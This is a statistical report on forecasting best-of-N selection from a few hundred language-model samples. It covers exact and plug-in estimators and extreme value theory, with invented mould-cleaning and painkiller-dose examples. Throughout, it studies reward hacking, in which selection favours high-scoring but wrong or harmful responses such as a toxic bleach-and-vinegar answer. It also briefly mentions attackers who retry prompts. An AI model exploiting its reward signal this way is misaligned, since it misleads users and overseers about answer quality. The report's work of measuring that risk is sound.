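# Forecasting the outcome of best-of-N selection from a few hundred samples with extreme value theory

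## What is being forecast?

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt N times, a second program scores each response, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Practitioners also call this rejection sampling or reranking. In a product N might be 4 or 64, but several questions about the method concern N in the thousands or hundreds of thousands, where running it is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast the result from a few hundred ordinary responses. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

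A language model picks its words partly at random, so each prompt has a distribution of possible responses. The *base policy* is the model without any selection among its responses. The *score* usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) points out that this training captures only relative preferences within a prompt, so scores of 2.4 on one question and 1.9 on another do not show which answer is better.

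*True reward* is how good a response really is, for example whether a sum is correct. The score only approximates it, and selecting for a high score makes the approximation worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. *Harm* is a measured bad property of a response, which the score may or may not penalise.

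Suppose someone asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the model answers four times.

| Draw | Advice | Score | Good answer? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scrub with washing-up liquid | 1.1 | no | no |
| 2 | Diluted bleach, window open | 2.4 | yes | no |
| 3 | Wait for the wall to dry | 0.3 | no | no |
| 4 | Bleach mixed with vinegar, explained at length | 2.9 | no | yes (toxic gas) |

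With only the first three draws, the method returns the second response, which is good and harmless. The fourth response is harmful but gets the highest score, so the method returns it instead. If the reward model had scored it only 2.0, the user would have seen the second response, even though one of the four responses was harmful.

### Four quantities

The first quantity one might forecast is the expected top score, the average of the largest of N scores over many repetitions. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) define it this way in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* and set out to estimate it from far fewer than N samples. Here n is the number of samples in hand and N is the larger number in the forecast. The expected top score never falls as N grows.

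The expected true reward of the chosen response can fall as N grows. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze a case in which correct and incorrect answers both have Gaussian scores, with a higher mean for correct answers and a wider spread for incorrect ones. A few extra draws raise the chance of choosing a correct answer. As N increases further, the top score keeps rising, but the chance that it belongs to a correct answer goes to zero.

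The expected harm of the chosen response has the same structure, with harm in place of true reward. It is easy to confuse with the chance that at least one of the N responses is harmful. If a single response is harmful with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, regardless of the scores. For p of one in a thousand, it is 63% at N = 1,000 and above 99.99% at N = 10,000. When harm is yes-or-no, this chance is at least as large as the expected harm of the chosen response, and can be far larger. A reward model that always ranked harmful responses last would keep the expected harm of the choice near zero even when at least one response was almost certain to be harmful. The expected harm of the choice is what matters when users see only the chosen response, while the chance of at least one harmful response matters when every response reaches somebody, or when an attacker tries N times and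 keeps whatever works.

### Where the winner sits

Every quantity that concerns the winner can be calculated using one formula, the density of the winner's quantile. A response's quantile u is the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. If the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, these quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1. A response at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1).

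Now let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u. This is the *calibration curve*, and there is another one for harm. Averaging it over the winner's position gives

expected true reward of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give a short proof and credit the framework to Khalaf and colleagues. Replacing Q(u) with the score at quantile u gives the expected top score. The formula does not cover the chance of at least one harmful response, because that chance is a property of the whole batch.

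The density N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. The winner comes from the top 1/N of the distribution about 63% of the time and from the top 3/N about 95% of the time, so best-of-N depends mainly on roughly the top 1/N. Gui and colleagues show that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ, the expected true rewards they imply differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of the true reward.

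The effect can be sharp. Suppose 70% of responses are good at every score level except the top 0.1%, where only 20% are. The formula gives an expected true reward of 0.695 at N = 10, 0.38 at N = 1,000 and 0.20 at N = 10,000. A set of 300 responses has a 74% chance of containing nothing from that top 0.1%, and then no analysis of the 300 could reveal the drop.

### Why large N matters

The most obvious reason to forecast is that generating and scoring many responses is expensive. Yano and colleagues could check their theory because a collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs already existed. They still had to score all of the nearly 29 million responses. Few developers would generate and score that many for each new model. Jacobson and colleagues note that bigger batches also tend to take longer, because a batch is complete only when its longest response is, and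 that response tends to be longer in a bigger batch.

Deployment also multiplies attempts, even when no one selects among them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts safety tests, which use hundreds to thousands of queries, with deployed models, which process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore occur daily in deployment.

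The last reason is that large N stands in for strong optimisation of any kind. The usual measure of how far selection has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the new distribution of responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a useful comparison. Keeping only responses from a set that has probability p under the base policy gives a divergence of −log p, so taking exactly the top 1/N would give log N. Best-of-N comes to slightly less. Relative to a uniform quantile, the winner's quantile u has become N·u^(N−1) times as likely, and since log u averages −1/N for the winner, the average logarithm is

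log N − (N − 1)/N.

At N = 100,000 this is about 10.5 nats.

Several papers had used the expression as an exact value for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, selection returns the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit. The gap arises because draws can repeat the same response, and the paper shows that it is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two draws are identical. At N = 100,000 this guarantee is useful only if that probability is well below one in twenty billion, which is plausible for long free-form answers but not for one-word ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment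 In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gave a different proof of the same upper bound on the divergence, and showed that it holds with equality when every response has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise its score, can reach a KL divergence close to the figure of 10.5 nats. OpenAI reported that in its settings, such as summarisation, training typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-N would need an N of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-N up to 60,000, with a larger reward model standing in for true reward, and found that true reward rose and then declined. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods,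 because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for the same change in score. A forecast at N = 100,000 is therefore a rough guide at best to what a heavily trained model would do.

### Three kinds of tail

How fast the top score grows with N depends on the upper tail of the scores, meaning how high values become rare. Extreme value theory sorts nearly all common continuous distributions into three kinds. A *bounded* tail has an end point, as when a grader cannot award more than 10, and the top score approaches that ceiling in ever smaller steps. An *exponential-type* tail has no ceiling, but high scores become rare very fast. If the tail is exactly exponential, each tenfold increase in N adds the same amount to the expected top score. The Gaussian is also of this kind, but its steps slowly shrink. Its expected top score is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean at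 N = 1,000, 3.9 at 10,000 and 4.4 at 100,000. With a *power-law* tail, each tenfold increase in N multiplies the top score by a roughly constant factor, and a single draw can be far higher than all the earlier ones.

"Heavy tail" usually means a power law, but *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the phrase differently. The paper estimates the tail separately for each prompt. It first rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, then calls a tail heavy when many responses lie close to the maximum. In this report's terms, that tail is bounded.

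The type of tail directly affects only the expected top score. Replacing every score by its exponential turns an exponential tail into a power law but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-N selects the same response, with the same true reward and the same harm. True reward and harm depend only on the ranking, through the calibration curve.

### The running example

Suppose a parent asks a model for the right dose of a liquid painkiller for a child of a given weight, and a developer has 300 scored responses to that prompt. A response has true reward 1 if the dose is right and 0 otherwise, and it counts as harmful if it names a dangerously high dose. After rescaling, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the highest is 2.9. The dose is right in 210 of the 300 responses, and in 27 of the 30 with the highest scores. None of the responses is harmful. The data are invented, but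 a careful developer might have data of this size and kind. The developer wants forecasts for three values of N.

| N | Share of responses that matters most | Expected number of the 300 in that share | Chance that the winner outscores all 300 | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | top 0.1% | 0.3 | 77% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | top 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | top 0.001% | 0.003 | 99.7% | 10.5 |

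The fourth column needs no assumption about the tail. If we pool the 300 old responses with N new ones, each of the N + 300 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the highest score is among the new ones with probability N/(N + 300). Even at N = 1,000, the winner will probably score higher than any response the developer has seen. Exact finite-sample estimators cover what we can still learn from the 300 responses without any theory of tails.

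These calculations assume that all the responses, old and new, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, with the same model, prompt, sampling settings and reward model. The assumption fails if an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, or if a search procedure uses its later draws to continue promising partial answers.

Pooling samples across prompts changes what is being forecast. Three responses to each of 100 prompts also make 300 samples, but raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so the highest score may only show which prompt tends to get high scores from the reward model. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking responses within each prompt and averaging the resulting calibration curves. The formula then gives the average true reward over prompts at a given N.

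The chance of at least one harmful response depends on how the draws are spread across prompts, as well as on the average rate of harm. If one prompt in a hundred produces harm a tenth of the time and the others never do, the overall rate is one in a thousand. A thousand draws on one randomly chosen prompt then have about a 1% chance of containing a harmful response, because 99% of prompts are safe. With one draw on each of a thousand randomly chosen prompts, the chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this second kind of risk. They write it as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces the behaviour, and they find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest pᵢ.

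## How far do the samples alone reach?

A set of 300 responses contains many smaller best-of-N experiments. Any ten responses picked without looking at the scores make a fair best-of-10 draw, and there are more than 10^18 ways to pick ten. The average result over all these draws is a good estimate for N = 10 and needs no theory of tails. A short counting argument gives that average without listing the draws.

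### Exact estimates up to N = n

Sort the n responses from the lowest score to the highest, and draw N of them at random without replacement. The j-th response wins exactly when the draw includes it and takes its other N − 1 members from the j − 1 responses below. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then C(j − 1, N − 1) of the C(n, N) equally likely draws have the j-th response as winner, so its weight is

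C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N).

Multiplying each response's value by its weight and adding the results gives an estimate of any property of the winner, such as its score, true reward or harm. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, sets out this estimator for best-of-N and explains why it is unbiased, meaning right on average. Each subset of N independent responses is a best-of-N experiment, so its winner has the correct expected value, and so does the average of such winners. Tied responses each get the mean value of their group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes in its study of image generators.

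Suppose the question about mould on bathroom tiles gets a fifth response, which recommends white vinegar on its own. It is good and harmless, and it scores 1.8. These are the weights for the five responses:

| Score | Good? | Harmful? | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | no | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | no | no | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | yes | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
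| 2.4 | yes | no | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2.9 | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

At N = 3, the response with score 2.4 is selected if the other two responses drawn are among the three that score below it, which happens in three of the ten possible groups of three. Adding up the columns gives the estimates.

| Estimate | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
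| Expected top score | 1.70 | 2.35 | 2.64 | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| Expected true reward | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected harm | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The top score keeps rising as N grows, while true reward peaks at N = 2 and then falls. The estimates in the last column are unbiased like the others, but they depend entirely on the bleach-and-vinegar response. Another five draws could easily have given a good answer the highest score, and then the estimates at N = 5 would have been 1 for true reward and 0 for harm.

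The top response has weight N/n, and the weights below it shrink roughly geometrically. With 300 responses, the top one has a tenth of the total weight at N = 30, half at N = 150 and all of it at N = 300. If a yes-or-no property is about equally common throughout the top of the ranking, its estimate is as noisy as a plain average of 19 responses at N = 30, five at N = 100 and one at N = 300.

In the painkiller example, 27 of the 30 highest-scoring responses give the right dose. The expected true reward at N = 30 is therefore around 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.07, which rises to about 0.13 at N = 100. At N = 300, the estimate is 1 if the highest-scoring response gives the right dose and 0 otherwise.

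Whether the standard error of the estimated expected top score grows or shrinks with N depends on the tail of the score distribution. If the scores are exponential with mean 1, the standard error grows from 0.06 at N = 1 to 1.28 at N = 300. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, it shrinks from 0.017 to 0.003, because the highest of 300 uniform values is almost always close to 1.

More data does not solve this if N grows in proportion to n. An estimate for N = 3 million from 3 million responses still depends on one response. *Parametric and nonparametric probability distribution estimators of sample maximum* (Moriyama, 2021) cites a proof by Novak that, without assumptions about the underlying distribution, no estimator of the distribution of the largest of N future values converges to the truth unless N/n goes to zero.

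### Above N = n

Nobody can choose 1,000 different responses from 300, so the exact estimator stops at N = n. A close relative does not. If a share F(x) of the base policy's responses score at most x, the top score of N draws is at most x with probability F(x)^N. The *plug-in estimator* replaces the unknown F with the shares observed in the sample, which gives the j-th response the weight

(j/n)^N − ((j − 1)/n)^N.

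This amounts to drawing N times from the 300 responses with replacement, so the same response can appear more than once.

Researchers have disagreed about which of the two estimators to use when N is at most n. Their debate concerned a related problem, predicting how good the best of N training runs of a neural network would be. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the plug-in estimate of the expected maximum is too low on average whenever N is above 1 and the values vary continuously. In one of their simulations, with 25 runs and N between 20 and 25, the average plug-in estimate was higher for the worse of two networks. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the exact estimator varies more from sample to sample, and that this difference grows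 with N. They recommended the plug-in estimator because, with 30 simulated runs, it had the smaller mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, and led to the wrong choice between two text classifiers less often. Their case is reasonable for comparing two models at N close to n. When N is far below n, the choice hardly matters because the two estimators give the samples nearly the same weights.

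When N exceeds n, the plug-in estimator still gives a forecast, but the forecast soon stops changing as N grows. The weight on the top response is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^N. With 300 responses, that is 63% at N = 300, 96% at N = 1,000 and almost exactly 100% at N = 10,000. The developer's highest score is 2.9, so the forecast of the expected top score is just under 2.9 at N = 1,000 and 2.9 at both 10,000 and 100,000. At the two larger values, the forecast of true reward is the true reward of the top response, whether that response is right or wrong.

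The amount this misses depends on the distribution. The table gives the true expected top score for four distributions. The Pareto distribution is a pure power law. Its tail index ξ, which describes the shape of the upper tail, is 0.5 here, so the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x².

| Scores | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
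| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.88 | 3.24 | 3.85 | 4.38 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 6.28 | 7.49 | 9.79 | 12.09 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.5, minimum 1 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 177 | 560 |

The value is N/(N + 1) for the uniform, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N for the exponential, and very nearly √(πN) for the Pareto. The Gaussian value comes from numerical integration. A common shortcut for the Gaussian is √(2 ln N), which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses as an upper bound that becomes exact as N goes to infinity. At N = 100,000 the shortcut gives 4.80, which is still 0.42 too high.

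The plug-in forecast cannot exceed the sample maximum, so on average it is no higher than the first column. At N = 100,000 it falls short by at least 1.5 standard deviations for the Gaussian and at least 5.8 for the exponential, which is nearly half the true value. For the Pareto it is too low by a factor of at least 18. For the uniform distribution the error is negligible, and a developer who knew that the scores had a hard ceiling and that the sample had nearly reached it could rely on the plug-in forecast.

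With 300 responses, it is easy to tell a uniform distribution from a Pareto one. It is much harder to tell whether a tail that looks Gaussian up to 2.9 stays Gaussian up to 4.4, because the sample contains almost no responses in that range. The chance that 300 responses include even one from the top 1/100,000 is 0.3%.

### No harmful response in 300

None of the 300 painkiller responses names a dangerously high dose, so both estimators give an expected harm of zero at every N they cover. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the probability of seeing none in 300 samples is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. This is an instance of the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n after n trials without the event.

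The rule is familiar from drug trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects. Thoroughness matters here too, because if the developer's harm classifier catches only half of the harmful responses, the limit doubles to 2%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends instead a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 clean responses is about 1.5%.

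A limit of 1% is useful only for small N. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one harmful response is 4.9% in five draws, 95% in 300 draws and more than 99.99% in 1,000. So with the clean sample, the developer can promise a risk below 5% for N up to about five. For N = 100,000, the sample is compatible with any risk from almost zero to almost one. To promise a risk below 5% at N = 100,000, with the same confidence and no other assumptions, the developer would need nearly six million clean responses.

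A few hundred samples are no better at determining how harmful the chosen response will be, because that also depends on where the reward model ranks harmful responses. Suppose one response in 100,000 is harmful. Best-of-100,000 then returns a harmful response 63% of the time if the reward model scores those responses highest, and almost never if it scores them lowest. In both cases, a sample of 300 has a 99.7% chance of containing no harmful responses.

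### Smoothing the sample

A natural fix is to smooth the observed scores into a continuous distribution and draw from that. Kernel density estimation does this by putting a small bell curve on each observed score and averaging the curves. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) uses this method to decide which prompts should get more samples. It describes a draw from the smoothed distribution as picking one of the observed scores at random and adding Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is called the *bandwidth*. Scott's rule, a standard choice, sets the bandwidth near the standard deviation of the scores divided by the fifth root of n, which is about 0.32 for the painkiller scores.

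The smoothed forecast rises above the sample maximum. In 100,000 draws the analyst picks the top score of 2.9 about 333 times, and the largest of 333 noise terms averages nearly three bandwidths, so the forecast is roughly 3.8. But the extra 0.9 comes from the bandwidth rule and the bell curve, and would be the same if the true tail were exponential or a power law. For exponential scores with mean 1, the smoothed forecast at N = 100,000 averages about 7.2, but the true value is 12.09. For uniform scores the forecast is too high, at about 1.3, a score that no response can have. A wider bandwidth would raise both forecasts, which would improve the first and worsen the second, and the sample has no data above its maximum to settle the choice.

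Smoothing is more useful when N is smaller than the sample size. Moriyama tested a kernel version of the plug-in estimator on simulated samples of 256 and 4,096 values. For Pareto data, it did better than a fit based on extreme value theory when N was large or the tail was relatively light. But the largest N tested for a sample of n values was n^(3/4), which is 64 when n is 256. Smoothing also produces scores that have no response attached, so if a simulated score is 3.7, there is no text in which to check whether the dose is right.

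### From 1,000 responses to 60,000

The WebGPT developers introduced the finite-sample estimator to the study of reward hacking. They wanted to predict how much people would like the best of N answers without collecting human ratings at every N. They chose answers with one reward model and judged them with a second, trained on separate data, because the score used to pick the winner is biased upwards. Simulating each N separately would have required N new answers per trial, but the exact weights let them reuse one pool for every N. The predictions matched human preferences well up to N = 64, but *WebGPT* warns that for large enough N they would be too optimistic, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

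Gao and colleagues used the same estimator for their curves up to N = 60,000, both for the score and for the "gold" reward, their stand-in for true reward. This part of their work involves no extrapolation, since they generated enough responses to cover the largest N. They also made a forecast. After seeing results only up to N = 1,000, they proposed that the gold reward, measured from its starting value, follows

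d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

with KL the divergence of best-of-N from the base policy, and α and β fitted to the data. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula had predicted the gold reward well.

That success is evidence that a smooth trend can continue far beyond the data. But the extrapolation was shorter than it looks, because d grows very slowly with N. It rises by only about 30%, from 2.4 at N = 1,000 to 3.2 at N = 60,000. The curve was also an average over many prompts, whereas a developer with 300 responses to one question about painkillers has a single prompt, and single prompts behave much less regularly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was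 one about a pothole, at 0.55.

The same approach failed for the score, which one might have expected to be easier to predict. Gao and colleagues found that a straight line in d fitted poorly and that extrapolations from the gold reward's formula were systematically too low.

More recent papers use the same estimator but mostly don't extrapolate. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* computes exact curves from a fixed pool of images for each prompt. It judges each image as correct or not, whereas Gao and colleagues used a second reward model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* applies the weights to each response's rank within its pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winner's expected rank is N/(N + 1) in theory, and the paper's curves stay within about 0.001 of that value when N is 80 or more.

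Gui and colleagues compute their curves from pools of 256 answers to mathematics problems and 32 responses to prompts from a public benchmark, and they don't extend the curves to N larger than the pool. They prove that this limit is necessary without assumptions about the tail. For any calibration curve and any pool size, a second calibration curve exists that gives almost the same expected true reward at every N up to the pool size, but under which the benefit of selection eventually disappears. They advise practitioners never to extend a rising curve beyond the pool size, and to study the tails of the scores directly.

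## What can be learned from the maxima of small blocks?

From the 300 painkiller scores, the developer can estimate how the expected top score grows from N = 20 to N = 40 to N = 80. Extreme value theory gives a rule for extrapolating that growth to N = 100,000. For most common continuous distributions with a tail index ξ below 1, each doubling of N eventually adds 2^ξ times as much to the expected top score as the previous doubling. With ξ = 0.5, each doubling adds 41% more than the last; with ξ = 0, it adds the same amount; and with ξ = −1, it adds half as much. The *block maxima* method estimates ξ by splitting the samples into equal groups and using the highest score from each.

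### The limit theorem

The top score of b independent draws is at most x with probability F(x)^b, where F is again the distribution function of the scores. As b grows, this distribution slides up towards the highest possible score, or off to infinity, so its shape only becomes visible after recentring and rescaling. Suppose that for some constants c_b > 0 and d_b, the distribution F(c_b·x + d_b)^b converges to a limit G(x) that does not put all its probability on one point. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem then leaves only one family for G, the *generalized extreme value* (GEV) distribution:

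G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) },

wherever the square bracket is positive. Here μ sets the location, σ > 0 the scale and ξ the shape. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}, the Gumbel distribution. Positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, which has a power-law upper tail, and negative ξ the Weibull type, which ends at μ − σ/ξ. Fisher and Tippett identified the three types in 1928. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit von Mises with the single formula, and Gnedenko with the first rigorous proof and with exact conditions on F.

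The list is this short because a maximum of maxima is still a maximum. Suppose the top scores of large blocks follow G, after rescaling. The highest of five such scores has distribution G⁵, but it is also the top score of one block five times as large, so it must follow G too, with a different location and scale. The same holds for any number of blocks. A limit therefore has to keep its shape when raised to a power, a property called *max-stability*, and only the GEV distributions have it. Gaussian distributions play a similar role for sums, because the sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian.

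Max-stability is also what makes the forecast possible. If the maxima of blocks of 20 follow a GEV distribution, the top score of N draws is the highest of r = N/20 such maxima, and its distribution is G^r. Multiplying the exponent in the formula by r and rearranging gives another GEV distribution with the same ξ and

location μ_N = μ + σ(r^ξ − 1)/ξ, scale σ_N = σ·r^ξ.

For ξ = 0 the location is μ + σ ln r and the scale stays at σ.

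### Which limit a distribution has

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. When one does, F belongs to the *domain of attraction* of the limiting GEV type. The table gives the limiting ξ for some familiar distributions and the order of the remaining error for blocks of size b.

| Scores | Limiting ξ | Order of error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1 | 1/b |
| Beta, with density near 1 proportional to (1 − x)^(q−1) | −1/q | b^(−1/q) if q > 1 |
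| Exponential | 0 | 1/b |
| Gaussian | 0 | 1/log b |
| Lognormal | 0 | 1/√(log b) |
| Student-t with ν degrees of freedom | 1/ν | b^(−2/ν) if ν > 2 |
| Pareto, with chance of exceeding x proportional to x^(−α) | 1/α | 1/b |

Gnedenko's conditions concern how fast the chance of a high score falls. For a Student-t distribution, doubling a high score divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2^ν, which is power-law behaviour. For a Gaussian, raising any high score t by 1/t divides that chance by about e, which puts the Gaussian in the Gumbel domain. A ceiling does not by itself imply a negative ξ. In Smith and Weissman's example, the chance of exceeding t is exp(1/t) for negative t. No value can exceed zero, but the probability falls so quickly near that ceiling that the limit is Gumbel.

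For some distributions, the block maxima have no limiting distribution. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/log x, the tail is too heavy for any rescaling to work. The geometric and Poisson distributions fail because, as Smith and Weissman put it, they are "too lumpy". The highest of b geometric values varies over only a few whole numbers, however large b is, so its distribution never becomes smooth. This matters for coarse scores. If a grader awards whole marks from 1 to 10 and sometimes gives a 10, a large batch will almost always contain one. The top score is then easy to forecast without extreme value theory, and what the user sees depends on how the system breaks ties. Rounding does little harm if the steps are much smaller than the spread of the block maxima.

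Ordinary goodness-of-fit tests do not easily show which domain of attraction a reward model's scores belong to. Yano and colleagues fitted nine distributions to the scores of answers to mathematics problems. For correct answers scored by one reward model, the Gaussian passed the test 47% of the time and the Student-t 53%. The maxima of these two distributions have different limits. The distributions can agree closely over nearly all the scores in a sample and still give very different forecasts for N = 100,000.

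### From 15 maxima to N = 100,000

The developer shuffles the 300 scores, splits them into 15 blocks of 20 and keeps the highest score in each. Suppose the results, sorted and rounded, are

1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9.

There are two common ways to fit the GEV distribution to the block maxima. Maximum likelihood uses a numerical search to find the μ, σ and ξ that make these 15 values most probable. *Probability-weighted moments* match certain weighted averages of the sorted maxima to the values that the GEV formula implies. *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method* (Dombry and Ferreira, 2017) states that the large-sample theory holds when ξ > −1/2 for maximum likelihood and when ξ < 1/2 for the moments. Uniform scores have ξ = −1, so the theory for maximum likelihood does not cover them.

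The moment method needs only arithmetic. The 15 maxima average 1.847, which estimates the expected top score at N = 20. Any two blocks make a batch of 40, and the larger maximum, averaged over all 105 pairs of blocks, is 2.118. Any four blocks make a batch of 80, and the average over all 1,365 groups of four is 2.382. The first doubling added 0.271 and the second 0.264, or 0.971 times as much. Since this ratio estimates 2^ξ,

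ξ = log₂ 0.971 = −0.04.

Ferreira and de Haan (2015), in *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory*, give this estimator in an equivalent form, as a simple variant of the usual one, which compares N = 20, 40 and 60. Write E₂₀ and E₄₀ for the first two averages and Γ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The other two parameters are

σ = ξ(E₄₀ − E₂₀) / [(2^ξ − 1)·Γ(1 − ξ)] = 0.41,

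μ = E₂₀ − σ[Γ(1 − ξ) − 1]/ξ = 1.63.

The expected top score at N then follows from the rescaled location and scale:

expected top score = μ_N + σ_N[Γ(1 − ξ) − 1]/ξ.

| N | r = N/20 | Location μ_N | Scale σ_N | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.09 | 0.34 | 3.28 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3.85 | 0.31 | 4.02 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 4.54 | 0.28 | 4.69 |

The plug-in forecast stopped at 2.9, the highest score in the sample, but this forecast keeps rising as N grows. The location μ_N is the *return level*, the score that the base policy exceeds on average once in N draws.

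The expected top score is finite only if ξ is below 1. Otherwise, the average over repeated runs does not converge, because eventually one run produces a score large enough to dominate the rest. According to teaching slides from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, the variance is infinite once ξ reaches 1/2. In such cases the return level or the median top score is a better target, since both exist for every ξ.

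The fit is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. For the same 15 maxima, the usual estimator, with N = 20, 40 and 60, gives ξ = −0.06 and a forecast of 4.51 instead of 4.69 at N = 100,000. The forecast is far more sensitive to changes in the data. If the highest score had been 3.3 instead of 2.9, which would not be unusual for 300 Gaussian scores, ξ would have been +0.09 and the forecast 7.2. With 15 blocks, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, several times the size of the estimate.

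Ferreira and de Haan's theorem on high quantiles justifies this kind of extrapolation for large samples, provided that log r divided by the square root of the number of blocks shrinks towards zero. In the example, that ratio is 1.0 at N = 1,000 and 2.2 at N = 100,000, so it extrapolates further than the theorem justifies.

The shuffle also adds some random error. A hydrologist's blocks are usually years, but a model's responses come in no meaningful order, and another shuffle would give a different set of 15 maxima. The developer can remove this error by applying the exact finite-sample weights to all 300 scores at N = 20, 40 and 80. This gives the average of each of the three estimates over every possible split, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

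### Why Gaussian scores seem to have a ceiling

Everything so far assumes that blocks of 20 are large enough for the GEV formula to hold. Ferreira and de Haan remark that users of the method generally take this for granted. It is a poor assumption for Gaussian scores, because their maxima approach the limit with what Fisher and Tippett called "extreme slowness". Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, proved that even with the best possible constants, the largest gap between the true distribution function and the Gumbel one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log b. Hall's upper bound on the gap was 3/log b, and Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, reduced it to 1/log b. At b = 100,000 the improved bound is still 0.087.

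Slow convergence causes little error if the scores are known to be Gaussian. Yano and colleagues use a standard formula to compute the Gumbel location and scale from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. For standard Gaussian scores at N = 100,000, the formula gives an expected top score of 4.42, while the true value is 4.38. At N = 32 they report an average deviation of 3–4%, so their early-stopping rule always takes at least 32 draws. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use similar constants to approximate which responses best-of-N selects, assuming that scores follow a mixture of Gaussians.

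Small blocks can give a biased estimate of ξ. Gaussian scores have ξ = 0, so each doubling of N eventually raises the expected top score by almost the same amount. Over any practical range, though, each doubling adds less than the last, as it would if the scores had an upper limit. The exact expected top scores at N = 20, 40 and 80 are 1.867, 2.161 and 2.427. The second increase is 0.907 times the first, so even an analyst with unlimited blocks of 20, and hence no sampling error, would estimate ξ at −0.14 instead of 0.

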